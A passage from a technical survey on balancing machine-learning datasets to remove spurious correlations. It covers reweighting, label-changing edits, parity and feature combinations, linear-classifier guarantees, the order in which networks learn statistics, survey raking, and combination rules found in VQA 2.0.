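In MultiNLI, the average imbalance nearly quadrupled from 0.022, so by this measure the method did worse than leaving all the weights equal. This can happen because the method minimises squared differences rather than the average absolute difference, and MultiNLI had little imbalance to remove.

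The SNLI result is also modest, and words like "nobody" make it hard to improve. By the same paper's count, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples in SNLI's training data. For the three labels to have equal weight, those 13 examples would need twice the total weight of the contradictions, so each would count as much as 364 contradictions. If a word has no examples with one of the labels, no set of weights can balance it and the method has to leave it out, as happened with "recess" in SNLI.

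The examples that get extra weight because they break a correlation may also be poor examples. In SNLI, the word "favorite" usually appears in examples labelled neutral, since a photo caption rarely reveals somebody's favorite thing. Examples that contain the word but have another label are more likely to be strange or mislabelled.

Features outside the list can also become less balanced. In the three datasets where the balance of single words improved, the average imbalance of 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words rose. In SNLI, it rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

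### Local edits

A local edit is a small change to an existing example, after which somebody decides the label again. Gardner and colleagues ask when a set of edited examples will be balanced, given that the originals may not be. They use three quantities for each feature, which we can again take to be a word in a two-label dataset:

- r, the rejection probability in their model of biased writing
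- e, the share of edited texts with the word that did not contain it before the edit
- s, the edit sensitivity, which is the share of edited texts with the word whose label changed in the edit

Their Proposition 1 states that, under strong independence assumptions, the edited data are balanced for the word if and only if the source was unbiased (r = 0), the edits added the word wherever it now occurs (e = 1), or half of the edits changed the label (s = 1/2).

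To see why, take the edited texts that contain the word. A share 1 − e of them had the word before the edit, and the original labels of these were positive at the biased rate 1/(2−r). The rest did not have it, and their original labels were positive half the time. The edit then reverses a share s of the labels. Rearranging the terms gives

p(positive after editing) − 1/2 = (1/(2−r) − 1/2) × (1 − e) × (1 − 2s)

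The first factor on the right is the original skew, and the other two determine how much of it is left. The product is zero if any factor is zero, which gives the three conditions.

If the source is already unbiased, there is nothing to fix. For e = 1 to hold for every word, the edits would have to remove every original word from every text, and they would no longer be small, so s = 1/2 is the only practical aim. For "amazing", with 300 positive and 100 negative reviews and no edits that add the word, the formula gives the following rates.

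| Edit sensitivity s | Positive share among edited reviews with "amazing" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.429 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

Gardner and colleagues compared this with two sets of edits from earlier work. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a paragraph, people had edited the questions, and the median edit sensitivity across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were skewed toward "yes", but almost none in the edited questions deviated significantly from balance. In IMDb, a dataset of film reviews, every edit had changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word. The edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals.

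The contrast fits the proposition, but it comes from only two datasets. The edited sets were also small, so some of the BoolQ words may have been too rare for the test to flag. The IMDb result has two possible explanations. According to the formula, a sensitivity of 1 reverses the skew of every word that stays in place, and the spread of label rates would look much the same after a reversal. But people who make a review negative also tend to replace words like "amazing" with words like "dreadful". When they do, "amazing" stays with the positive reviews and its skew does not change.

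This second explanation violates the proposition's assumptions that words occur independently of one another and that the chance of an edit changing a word is unrelated to the chance of it changing the label. Without these assumptions, edits can make balanced data worse even if exactly half of them change the label. Suppose an editor makes negative reviews positive by adding "amazing", and changes only an actor's name in an equal number of other reviews. Half of the edits change the label, yet every review with a newly added "amazing" is positive.

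Gardner and colleagues don't think human edits can meet the assumptions, and they treat the proposition as a guideline rather than a guarantee. They advise dataset builders to aim for about half the edits to change the label, to keep whether an edit changes the label unrelated to which words it changes, and to check the sensitivity and the label rates as the data come in. They also suggest using different editing procedures for the training and test sets, so any new artifacts are less likely to appear in both.

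The proposition applies to the edited examples alone. If the originals stay in the dataset, changing every label can also work, provided the word itself stays the same. A positive rate of 0.75 among original reviews containing "amazing" and 0.25 among an equal number of edited ones averages to 0.5. Schuster and colleagues' test set and the GPT-5 mini edits both use this approach, keeping a claim or hypothesis fixed while changing its label. However, the editor must then change other text to change the label, which can create new clues. If GPT-5 mini often moves people inside to contradict "outside", for example, "inside" in a premise may become a sign of contradiction.

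## What single-feature balance guarantees and what it leaves learnable

Even when each individual feature in a dataset is exactly balanced, the features together can still determine every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with a training set of four two-word phrases, each expressing a positive (+) or negative (−) opinion.

| | good | bad |
|---|---|---|
| very | + | − |
| not | − | + |

Each of the four words occurs in one positive phrase and one negative phrase, so its label rate is exactly 0.5. Knowing only that a phrase contains "good" therefore doesn't help predict its label, but knowing both words is enough to determine it. In information theory, the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers provides one bit of information. Either word alone provides zero bits about the label, and the two together provide the full bit.

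A model can get all four phrases right by learning that "not" reverses the adjective and "very" does not, or by memorising the pairs as four unrelated facts. To tell the two apart, Schwartz and Stanovsky add two test phrases, "not very good" (negative) and "good" (positive). The memorising model finds "very good" inside the first phrase and wrongly answers positive. The second phrase contains no pair, so the model has to guess.

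Balancing the words therefore leaves a shortcut in the pairs. But the pairs also carry the meaning, since understanding "not good" requires reading the two words together. Balancing the pairs as well would remove the shortcut, but it would also leave nothing to learn from these phrases.

The example also needs an unusual amount of negation. Eisenstein (2022) calculates the amount in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using a toy grammar in which each sentence combines a plain or negated verb ("was" or "wasn't") with a positive or negative adjective. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of positive and negative sentences that have a plain verb. The remaining sentences use a negated verb and the opposite adjective, as in "wasn't disappointing". The verb is balanced if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective is balanced if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when β₊ and β₋ are 1/2, so half of all sentences would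 have to contain a negation.

If writers use negation in 10% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones, the verb is balanced, but 90% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive. This can happen even if no writer is biased. Eisenstein points out that a larger grammar adds more such conditions, which makes full balance extremely rare in practice.

### Combinations of any size

The four phrases are the smallest case of a pattern called parity. If we count "very" and "good" as +1 and "not" and "bad" as −1, the label is the product of the two numbers. With k features, the rule is

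y = x₁ · x₂ · … · x_k

If every combination of values is equally frequent, any set of fewer than k features carries no information about the label. Even if we know all the features but one, the last is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and it determines the sign of the product.

The eight sentences of the form "It is true/false that the film is/isn't good/bad" are an example with k = 3. "It is false that the film isn't good" is positive, and changing any one of the three choices makes it negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative sentences, as does each pair of words from different choices, but all three words together determine the label.

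*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a harder version, in which the k relevant features are hidden among n features and the others are random. A learner that has found all but one of the relevant features cannot tell that it is close, because the product of any wrong set has zero correlation with the label. If 4 of 30 features are relevant, there are 27,405 possible sets.

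The difficulty is computational. On the order of k log n examples are enough to identify the right set, but the number of steps that a broad class of learning algorithms needs to find it grows roughly as n^k. Larger combinations are therefore much harder to find, even though they determine the label just as completely.

### The guarantee for linear classifiers

Balancing individual features provides a guarantee only for linear classifiers. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, adds a constant, and bases its answer on the total. Many simple word-counting classifiers work this way.

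The guarantee depends on how often a feature occurs with each label. By Bayes' rule,

p(x_i | y) = p(y | x_i) · p(x_i) / p(y)

Under single-feature balance, p(y|x_i) is 1/|Y|. If the labels are equally frequent overall, p(y) is also 1/|Y|, so p(x_i|y) = p(x_i) by Bayes' rule. In SNLI, this would make "sleeping" as common in contradictions as in entailments. The average feature vector, which lists the frequency of every feature, is then the same for every label.

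This argument requires equal label frequencies. Suppose that each word appears in as many positive reviews as negative ones, but 60% of the reviews are negative. The average positive review must then contain 1.5 times as many different words as the average negative one, because the same total is spread over fewer reviews. A classifier could use this difference in length to predict the label. The null feature in Wu and colleagues' filter guards against this.

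*LEACE* (2023) is a paper about removing information on a chosen concept from a neural network's internal representations. It proves that if the average feature vector is the same for every label, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant answer, for any convex loss. Conversely, if no linear predictor can beat the best constant answer under any convex loss, the averages must be equal.

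A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the two losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label.

The proof starts with the examples that share one label. Their average loss is at least as high as the loss at their average score, because the loss is convex. Their average score is the score of their average feature vector, because the predictor is linear. This vector is the same for every label, so the predictor can do no better than a constant that gives every example the vector's score.

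Accuracy is not a convex loss. It penalizes a wrong answer equally whether the score misses the threshold by a little or a lot, and a linear classifier can exploit this. One such classifier gives "very" and "good" one point each, subtracts 1.5, and predicts positive if the result is above zero. The table shows its results on the four phrases, with scores converted to probabilities by the logistic function, as is standard.

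| Phrase | Label | Score | Answer | Probability of positive | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | + | 0.5 | + | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| very bad | − | −0.5 | − | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| not good | − | −0.5 | − | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| not bad | + | −1.5 | − | 0.18 | 1.70 |

Three of the four answers are right, although every word is balanced. The average score is −0.5 for both labels, as the theorem requires. The average cross-entropy is 0.78, which is worse than the 0.69 from assigning every phrase a probability of 0.5, because the score for the one wrong answer is so far off.

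No linear classifier can get all four right. "Very good" and "not bad" together contain the same four words as "very bad" and "not good", so the scores of the first two must add up to the same total as the scores of the last two. But if all four answers were right, the first total would be positive and the second negative.

In other datasets, a linear rule can come much closer to perfect accuracy. Suppose that every positive review contains exactly one of ten particular words, with each word equally common. Nine in ten negative reviews contain none of the words, and the rest contain all ten. Each word occurs in 10% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, so it is balanced. But the rule "positive if the review contains any of the ten words" is right for every positive review and 90% of the negative ones, so its accuracy is 95% if the labels are equally frequent. Real reviews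 would hardly ever look like this, but the example shows that balance alone puts no useful upper limit on a linear rule's accuracy.

Ordinary training would not find that rule, because it minimises cross-entropy or a similar loss. A linear classifier that minimises cross-entropy on exactly balanced data gives every example the same probability. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this result holds by construction for the data on which the averages were made equal, so it is not evidence about new data or nonlinear models. Similarly, if a dataset builder balances a training set and a word-counting classifier then can't learn anything from it, this confirms that the balancing worked, but a neural network may still learn a lot from the same data.

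Splitting a small balanced dataset can also push a linear classifier below chance. If it trains on three of the four phrases and gets them right, the equal sums force it to get the fourth wrong. The same happens to a lesser degree when a whole dataset is balanced and then split at random, because a word that appears slightly more often with positive labels in one part must appear slightly more often with negative labels in the other.

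Averages that are equal over a whole dataset can still differ within parts of it. Among the phrases with "very", for instance, "good" predicts the label perfectly. He et al. found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They used the method from *LEACE* to edit image representations so that the average was the same for patients with and without a chest tube, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

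He and colleagues edited the representations rather than the mix of examples, but imposed the same condition of equal averages. In CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, similar information remained after the edit in all four image models they tested.

### How weak clues add up

The pairs in the four phrases determine the label, but pairs that are only slightly informative can also reveal it if there are enough of them. Suppose 60% of film reviews that mention both the plot and the cast, or neither, are positive, compared with 40% of those that mention only one. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones mention the plot, and the same is true of the cast, both features are balanced. The pair carries only about 0.03 bits of information about the label.

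Now suppose there are 25 such pairs, made up of 50 different features, and each pair votes for the label it favours. If the pairs are independent given the label, the majority is right with probability

Σ (from m = 13 to 25) C(25, m) · 0.6^m · 0.4^(25−m) ≈ 0.85

where C(25, m) is the number of ways to choose m pairs out of 25. All 50 features are still balanced, yet the vote is right about 85% of the time. The next table gives the accuracy for other numbers of pairs, and for pairs that are right only 55% of the time.

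| Number of pairs | Accuracy if each is right 55% of the time | Accuracy if each is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 59% | 68% |
| 25 | 69% | 85% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% |

If each pair's advantage over chance is halved, the vote needs about four times as many pairs for the same accuracy. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs, so a tiny fraction of them could be enough.

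The vote's accuracy depends heavily on the assumption that the pairs are independent. If a single writing habit produces several of them, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and if all 25 always agreed, the vote would be right only 60% of the time. Rare pairs can also mislead the learner, because many of them look skewed by chance and will not help with new examples. The calculation therefore shows what balance permits, not what a typical dataset contains, though researchers have found predictive combinations in balanced benchmarks.

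The vote is a linear rule if each pair is treated as a feature. The guarantee for linear rules doesn't exclude it, because that guarantee covers only the balanced features. A neural network can compute such combinations in its inner layers, so it can use the vote if it learns them.

### What networks learn, and in what order

Neural networks tend to use simple statistics of their training data before complex ones. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) finds that they learn how frequent each label is before they use the input. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) finds that image classifiers then rely on means and covariances, and only later on higher-order statistics. The mean measures how often or how strongly each feature occurs, and the covariance measures how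 features vary together.

In a balanced dataset, the labels are equally frequent and each feature has the same mean for every label, so the frequencies and means a network would normally learn first don't help it predict the label. The covariances between features can still differ by label. In the four phrases, for example, "very" and "good" occur together in a positive phrase but never in a negative one.

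For text, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) represent each position as a list of zeros with a single 1 for the word that occurs there. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, they prove that every mean, covariance or higher-order statistic of these lists is exactly the frequency of some word or combination of words.

They also tested the order of learning directly. They trained image classifiers on photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and edited other photographs so that the means and covariances of one class matched those of another. A classifier that relied on these statistics should assign the edited photographs to the second class. One network, ConvNeXt, did so for more than 40% of them after about 1,000 of its 65,000 training steps, although a person would still recognise many of the original objects. The effect weakened as training went on. The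 networks also did well on artificial images that reproduced only the means before they did well on images that reproduced the covariances too.

Belrose and colleagues then tested copies of Pythia, a family of language models, saved at many stages of training. The test text was artificial and reproduced only the frequencies of single words (unigrams) or of adjacent word pairs (bigrams) in the training data. The models' loss reached its first low point on the unigram text earlier in training than on the bigram text.

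We have to translate these results before applying them to labels, because a language model predicts a word. A bigram, in which one word predicts the next, corresponds to a single word that predicts a label, and an interaction among three words corresponds to a word pair that predicts a label.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) tested interactions of this size and larger in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They trained a small model similar to BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words, on simple children's stories. To see what it had learned at each stage, they used restricted models to make altered copies of some of the stories. Each set of copies preserved only the interactions among a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words). The copies that preserved interactions among at most three tokens contain passages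 such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

| Largest interaction preserved in the copies | When the model stopped improving on them |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | still improving at 100,000 steps |

A small model trained to predict the next word learned in the same order. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that the copies may contain some larger interactions left over from the original stories, so the limits are not exact. Even so, one of the first things the model finished learning was the counterpart of a word pair that predicts a label.

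More recent work finds a similar order in language and image models. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that language models learn to predict tokens that depend on a short stretch of preceding text before they learn to predict those that need a long one. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), an image-generating network began to use higher-order correlations between pixels only after about 1,000 training steps.

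All of these networks trained on data in which the simple statistics were informative. Balancing removes the simplest ones, so we also need to know whether a network can learn combinations without them. Barak and colleagues' parity experiments address this, because no set of features smaller than the full combination gives any clue to the label. They tried 15 network designs with 10, 20 or 30 features, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered. For every combination of these settings, the network reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs, given a suitable learning rate. A simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, also succeeded, but needed at least 16 examples per step.

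Most of the designs showed no visible progress for a long time and then improved quickly. During the flat period, training was already strengthening the weights on the relevant features without yet affecting accuracy. So even if a network trained on balanced data stays at chance for a while, the data may still contain something to learn.

Rende and colleagues analysed a simplified model that may explain why learning starts slowly. In their equations, the weights that detect combinations of words grow in proportion to the weights that detect single-word clues. If there are no single-word clues and all the weights start at zero, they all stay at zero. Real networks start with small random weights, so they can escape this state, but slowly. Balancing may therefore delay the learning of word combinations, including those a model needs for the task, but not prevent it.

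The parity experiments are much cleaner than a text dataset because their features were random and independent, and the networks received new examples at every step. A text classifier trained from scratch has to search through thousands of words with a limited number of examples, but it may need only pairs, which are the easiest combinations to find.

Networks also do not always learn small combinations of features before larger ones. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks reliably learn interactions among few features and among very many, but underuse those in between. *Position* (2026), which reviews work on how networks change during training, raises the possibility that networks simply favour frequent patterns, and that these happen to be simple in natural data. If so, a common phrase such as "not bad" could be easier to learn than a rare single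 word.

Larger combinations also tend to be less reliable on new data. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), more than 70% of the effects of single features generalised, compared with about 33% of the interactions among six features. Medium-sized and large interactions grew mainly while the networks were overfitting, or learning details of the training data that do not carry over to new examples. If the same holds for balanced datasets, removing the single-word clues could make a network rely more on patterns that exist only in its training set.

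## Why balancing larger combinations does not solve the problem

If pairs of words still predict the label after single words are balanced, a dataset builder could balance the pairs as well, then the triples, and so on. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that there may be no good place to stop. Stopping early leaves shortcuts in the larger combinations, but balancing every combination up to the length of the longest document also removes the information a model needs to learn the task.

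### What full balance requires

Gardner and colleagues object to single-word clues because some context can always change what a word implies. In the first half of this dilemma, Schwartz and Stanovsky extend that objection to phrases. For example, sarcasm can reverse the negative opinion that "worst day ever" normally expresses. The argument is somewhat weaker for longer phrases, because less of the text remains to change their meaning, but it certainly applies to pairs and triples of words.

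If every sequence of words is balanced, up to whole documents, even the complete input provides no information about the label. Suppose the longest documents in a dataset have n words. Only copies of such a document contain all n of its words in order, since any other text containing them would have to be longer. To balance this sequence, the dataset must contain copies of the document with each label equally often. The same holds for shorter documents. Their words may also occur inside longer texts, but those texts are already balanced, so the copies of the shorter document must be balanced too.

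Data for a task with definite answers cannot be fully balanced. If the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, "The man is sleeping" is a contradiction. Full balance would require a copy of this pair labelled entailment and another labelled neutral, and both labels would be wrong. Removing or reweighting examples does not help, because every correct copy of the pair has the same label. The only fully balanced dataset with correct labels is therefore empty. People disagree about some pairs, but a dataset of only pairs on which they split evenly would teach a model nothing about entailment.

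Schwartz and Stanovsky are mainly concerned about filters such as AFLite, which use a model to find and remove easy examples. A stronger model can pick up subtler patterns, so they expect that filtering with ever stronger models would approach balancing every combination of features. The remaining examples would then contain no pattern that the model could use.

They assume that the builder does not add longer documents during balancing, which they note is the usual practice. If longer documents were allowed, a builder could balance the phrase "very good" by adding "not very good" with a negative label. All the labels would be correct, but the new three-word phrase would always have a negative label.

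### How the signal moves to larger combinations

Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate too much balancing by adding longer examples in the same way. They use the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Like the four phrases, its table is balanced for single features but not for pairs. To balance the pairs, they add a copy of each row with an asterisk in front and the label reversed.

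| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

Each pair of digits now occurs once with each label, and Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that no model could learn the function from this table. That is true only for a model that ignores the asterisk. Let m be 1 if the asterisk is present and 0 if it is absent. All eight rows then follow the rule

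y = x₁ XOR x₂ XOR m

which gives 1 when an odd number of the three values are 1. The pairs that include the asterisk are balanced too. For example, the two rows with an asterisk and a first digit of 0 have the labels 1 and 0. No pair predicts the label, but the three features together determine it. This is a three-way parity, and Barak and colleagues' experiments showed that neural networks can learn those. The asterisk works much like "it is false that" in English.

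The same trick works on any dataset with two equally frequent labels. If we add a copy of every example, with the opposite label and an extra marker feature, every combination of features without the marker is balanced, because each occurrence in an original example is matched by one in a copy with the other label. Combinations with the marker occur only in the copies, so their skew is the reverse of what it was in the original dataset without the marker. If the smallest informative combinations had k features before, they now have k + 1.

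Suppose that 75% of the film reviews containing "amazing" are positive. The builder copies every review, adds "The opposite of the following is true" to the start of each copy and reverses its label. The word "amazing" is now balanced, but 75% of the reviews that contain it and lack the opening sentence are still positive. The features a model could use to learn sentiment also now predict the label only in combination with the presence or absence of that sentence. Balancing combinations up to a certain size therefore does not reliably separate a shortcut from the task, because both can survive in combinations with one more feature.

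The general argument about full balance still holds, because the enlarged XOR table balances only pairs and its longest inputs have three symbols. But the table does not show that balancing pairs removes the signal. In principle, a task can still be learnable after balancing combinations of any size smaller than the full document, although a network may take much longer to learn larger combinations.

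### Most pairs are too rare to test or balance

Even balancing all the pairs would be out of reach for a real dataset. The 28,000 or so words that Gardner and colleagues tested in SNLI can form

28,000 × 27,999 / 2 ≈ 392 million

pairs. SNLI has 549,367 training examples, according to Wu and colleagues. If each contains 20 different words, it contains 190 pairs, and the whole training set contains about 104 million occurrences of pairs. At least 73% of the possible pairs then never occur, and the real share must be much higher, because common pairs such as "a" and "man" occur thousands of times.

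Testing so many pairs also requires a stricter correction for multiple tests. Dividing the significance level by 392 million instead of 28,000 raises the critical value of the z-statistic from about 4.96 to 6.57. This alone would increase the number of occurrences needed to detect a given bias by about 75%. The rarity of pairs matters more, as the following calculation shows for words that occur independently, each in 1% of SNLI's examples.

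| Feature | Expected occurrences | Critical value | Smallest label share that the test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 5,494 | 4.96 | 36% |
| Two words together | 55 | 6.57 | 75% |
| Three words together | 0.5 | 7.82 | cannot flag any |

In a balanced dataset, each of these words would appear with the contradiction label 33% of the time. The test can detect a small deviation from that share for a single word, but a pair of these words could appear with contradiction 70% of the time and still pass.

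Rare word pairs are also hard to balance. With three labels, a pair that occurs only once or twice cannot be balanced without new examples, and deleting every example that contains such a pair would probably remove most of the dataset. A builder can balance a pair that occurs once by writing two new examples, but if each has 20 different words, each also adds 189 other pairs, many of them rare.

Reweighting has a similar limit. There is one weight per example, and balancing each pair adds at least one equation that the weights must satisfy. Even if only 1% of the possible pairs occur in the data, that is about 3.9 million pairs for only 549,367 weights. Unless most of the equations are redundant, only weights of zero can satisfy them all.

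A dataset builder can reasonably ignore pairs that occur only twice, because a rule based on one of them would rarely apply to new examples. Wu and colleagues limited their filter to adjacent words and to the most skewed features for each label, but it still removed about 85% of their generated examples. With these limits, many weak clues may remain, and a model can combine them.

### Balancing one feature disturbs another

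Balancing one word can unbalance another, as with "amazing" and "plot", so a single round of corrections is not enough. Suppose word A occurs in 60 positive and 40 negative reviews, word B occurs in 50 of each, and half of the positive reviews containing A also contain B. To balance A, the dataset builder randomly deletes 20 of the positive reviews that contain it. On average, 10 of these also contain B, which leaves B in 40 positive and 50 negative reviews.

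The builder can then delete 10 of B's negative reviews. About one of these will contain A, so A ends up in 40 positive and 39 negative reviews. Each round of deletions creates a smaller imbalance than the one it fixes, so repeating the process might make the remaining imbalances negligible.

Survey statisticians do this with weights, in a procedure called raking or iterative proportional fitting. If a poll has too many men and too many people from one region, raking first adjusts the weights to match the known numbers of men and women in the population. It then adjusts them to match the regions, which upsets the first match somewhat, and repeats the two steps until both match. In *Auxiliary information* (2018), an example with two rows and three columns took seven iterations.

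The next table shows raking applied to words A and B in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. The aim is for each word to occur in 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

| Review contains | Positive, before | Negative, before | Positive, after | Negative, after | Positive share, before | Positive share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 5 | 25 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| A only | 30 | 35 | 25 | 41 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
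| B only | 20 | 45 | 25 | 41 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Neither | 20 | 15 | 25 | 9 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The positive reviews need only one adjustment. For the negative reviews, adjusting A leaves B with a total weight of 43.75 instead of 50, and then adjusting B leaves A at about 46. Each later adjustment closes about a third of the remaining gap.

Both words are now balanced, but their combination still predicts the label as well as before. The rule "positive if the review contains both words or neither" is right for 66% of the reweighted reviews, compared with 65% of the original ones.

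The reason is that raking multiplies whole groups of examples by the same number. Take the odds ratio among the negative reviews, which measures how strongly the two words go together:

(both × neither) / (A only × B only) = (5 × 15) / (35 × 45) ≈ 0.048

When raking multiplies the weights of all reviews with A by some factor, the factor appears once in the numerator of the odds ratio and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The same happens with B. After raking, the odds ratio is therefore still 0.048 among the negative reviews and 1 among the positive reviews. The pair is informative about the label because these two ratios differ.

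*Consistent Segregation Metrics* (2025) uses the method to compare labour market tables with different totals without changing the associations within them. It reports an odds ratio of about 12 both before and after applying it. *An Odds Ratio Based Inference Engine* (2013) also uses the method to update probabilities while keeping the original odds ratios. This property is useful in both papers but is a drawback for a dataset builder, who wants to remove some of the associations.

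Raking can also balance pairs of words if the builder specifies them as targets, but it leaves the associations among three words. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns pollsters that raking may leave such interactions unbalanced. It describes multilevel calibration weighting, which balances interactions approximately and gives priority to those among fewer characteristics. Pollsters can also use post-stratification, which weights every full combination of characteristics separately, but they need enough respondents in each combination. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which describes a survey-weighting package from Meta, therefore calls raking more suitable when there are many characteristics.

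Adding conditions can also make the original ones harder to meet. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images to captions, using data chosen so that gender and occupation were uncorrelated. In a second version of the data, they also removed correlations between gender and a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases. Compared with the first version, the second made models less likely to favour one gender in unrelated images, but more likely to associate gender with occupation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the conditions probably competed because the data could not satisfy all of them at once. Their algorithm allows for this by penalising violations instead of forbidding them.

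### Whether there is a workable middle

Schwartz and Stanovsky ask whether a "sweet spot" exists at which a dataset has no spurious correlations but still enough signal to learn from, and whether any balancing algorithm could find it. They leave both questions open, but accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and help models generalise.

Balancing can at least leave a model able to use a feature it needs to predict the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) includes a synthetic task in which the label is 1 if either the first two characters match or the character "2" is present, but not both. The presence of "2" can be independent of the label even though it is necessary for working out the label. The paper finds that balancing does not remove such features from a model's internal representation.

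Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, answer a narrower question than Schwartz and Stanovsky's. They start with one known factor that should not affect the prediction, such as the background of an animal photograph. To make this factor z independent of the label y, they give each example a weight of

P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

They then divide the input into a part related only to the label, one related only to the factor, and one related to both. In the photographs, these would be the animal's shape, the background, and features such as fur colour that depend on where the animal lives.

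They prove that, under two conditions, the best predictor on the balanced data performs equally well however strongly the factor and label are correlated in new data, and that no other predictor does better. First, in the balanced data, the part related only to the label must contain all of the input's information about the label. Second, this part must be independent of the factor among examples with the same label.

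Schrouff and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. They added red or blue noise to the images as the unwanted factor. In one variation, they also added a green cross whose position was related to the label. In another, the colour depended on both the label and a hidden factor, and they balanced only the hidden factor. The table gives accuracy on test images without these links, both overall and for the worst combination of label and factor.

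| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour correlated with label | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Colour balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Colour balanced, cross still informative | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Hidden factor balanced, colour depends on it and the label | 67.2% | 0.0% |

In the second row, balancing removed the shortcut and kept the task. The cross shows what happens if the builder overlooks another clue.

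In the last row, one colour appeared only when the label and the hidden factor were both 0. If both were evenly split, a rule based on colour alone would still be right 75% of the time in the balanced data. The worst group was probably digits with label 1 in the colour that appeared only with label 0 during training.

So an intermediate amount of balancing can work for a particular factor, but whether it does depends on how the data were generated, not on how large the balanced combinations are. Balancing can even create a dependency. Schrouff and colleagues show that when a text's content determines its label, as with ratings of how helpful a review is, balancing an unwanted factor against the label can make the content depend on that factor, even if the two were originally unrelated.

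Results on real data are mixed too. *When More is Less* (2023) combined patient data from two hospitals and equalised how common a disease was in each. This often, but not always, improved performance for the worst-served group.

Schrouff and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs from CelebA. About half of the people not labelled male in the dataset are blond, compared with 7% of those labelled male. Balancing hair colour against gender raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. They found no other attribute strongly correlated with hair colour in the balanced data, and suggest that several small correlations may have added up or that the dataset did not record the attribute responsible.

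## Feature combinations that still predict labels in balanced benchmarks

Several research teams have searched real datasets for combinations of features that predict the label. Few of these datasets balance every individual feature exactly. Most have equally frequent labels, and some also balance one part of the input, so the searches mainly show which correlations remain after partial balancing.

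A combination of features may predict the label because it carries the meaning, as "not good" does, so this is not necessarily a flaw in the dataset. To tell whether a rule based on a combination is a shortcut or part of the task, we need to know when the rule fails and whether models make the same mistakes it does.

### Question words and image objects in VQA 2.0

Goyal and colleagues balanced VQA 2.0 by pairing most questions with two images for which the answers differ. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the dataset for rules that combine words in the question with objects in the image.

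They described each training example as a list of yes/no features: which of about 13,000 words the question contained, which of 1,600 kinds of object a recognition program detected in the image, and which of 3,000 answers was correct. An algorithm then found groups of features that often occurred together. Each group that included an answer became a rule for predicting that answer from the other features.

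Dancette and colleagues kept rules that matched roughly eight or more training examples and gave the correct answer for at least 30% of them. They dropped a longer rule if it was correct less often than a shorter one with the same answer. This left about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which used both the question and the image.

There are fewer distinct patterns than that number suggests, because many rules overlap. For example, one rule about giraffes requires the words "what" and "animals", and another requires those words plus "these". In 92% of the examples that several rules matched, the most accurate rule used both the question and the image.

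One rule answers "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It matches 667 training examples and is right for 98.05% of them. In the validation set, which the search for rules did not use, it matches 291 examples and is right for all but three. In one exception, the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the image contains a racket, but the answer is "soccer."

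The combination probably predicts "tennis" much better than any of its three features does alone. Dancette and colleagues do not report how often each feature goes with "tennis" on its own, but even in the original VQA, "tennis" was the answer to only 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". A racket can also go with other answers, such as "tennis racket", which is the usual answer when the question contains "what", "this" and "holding".

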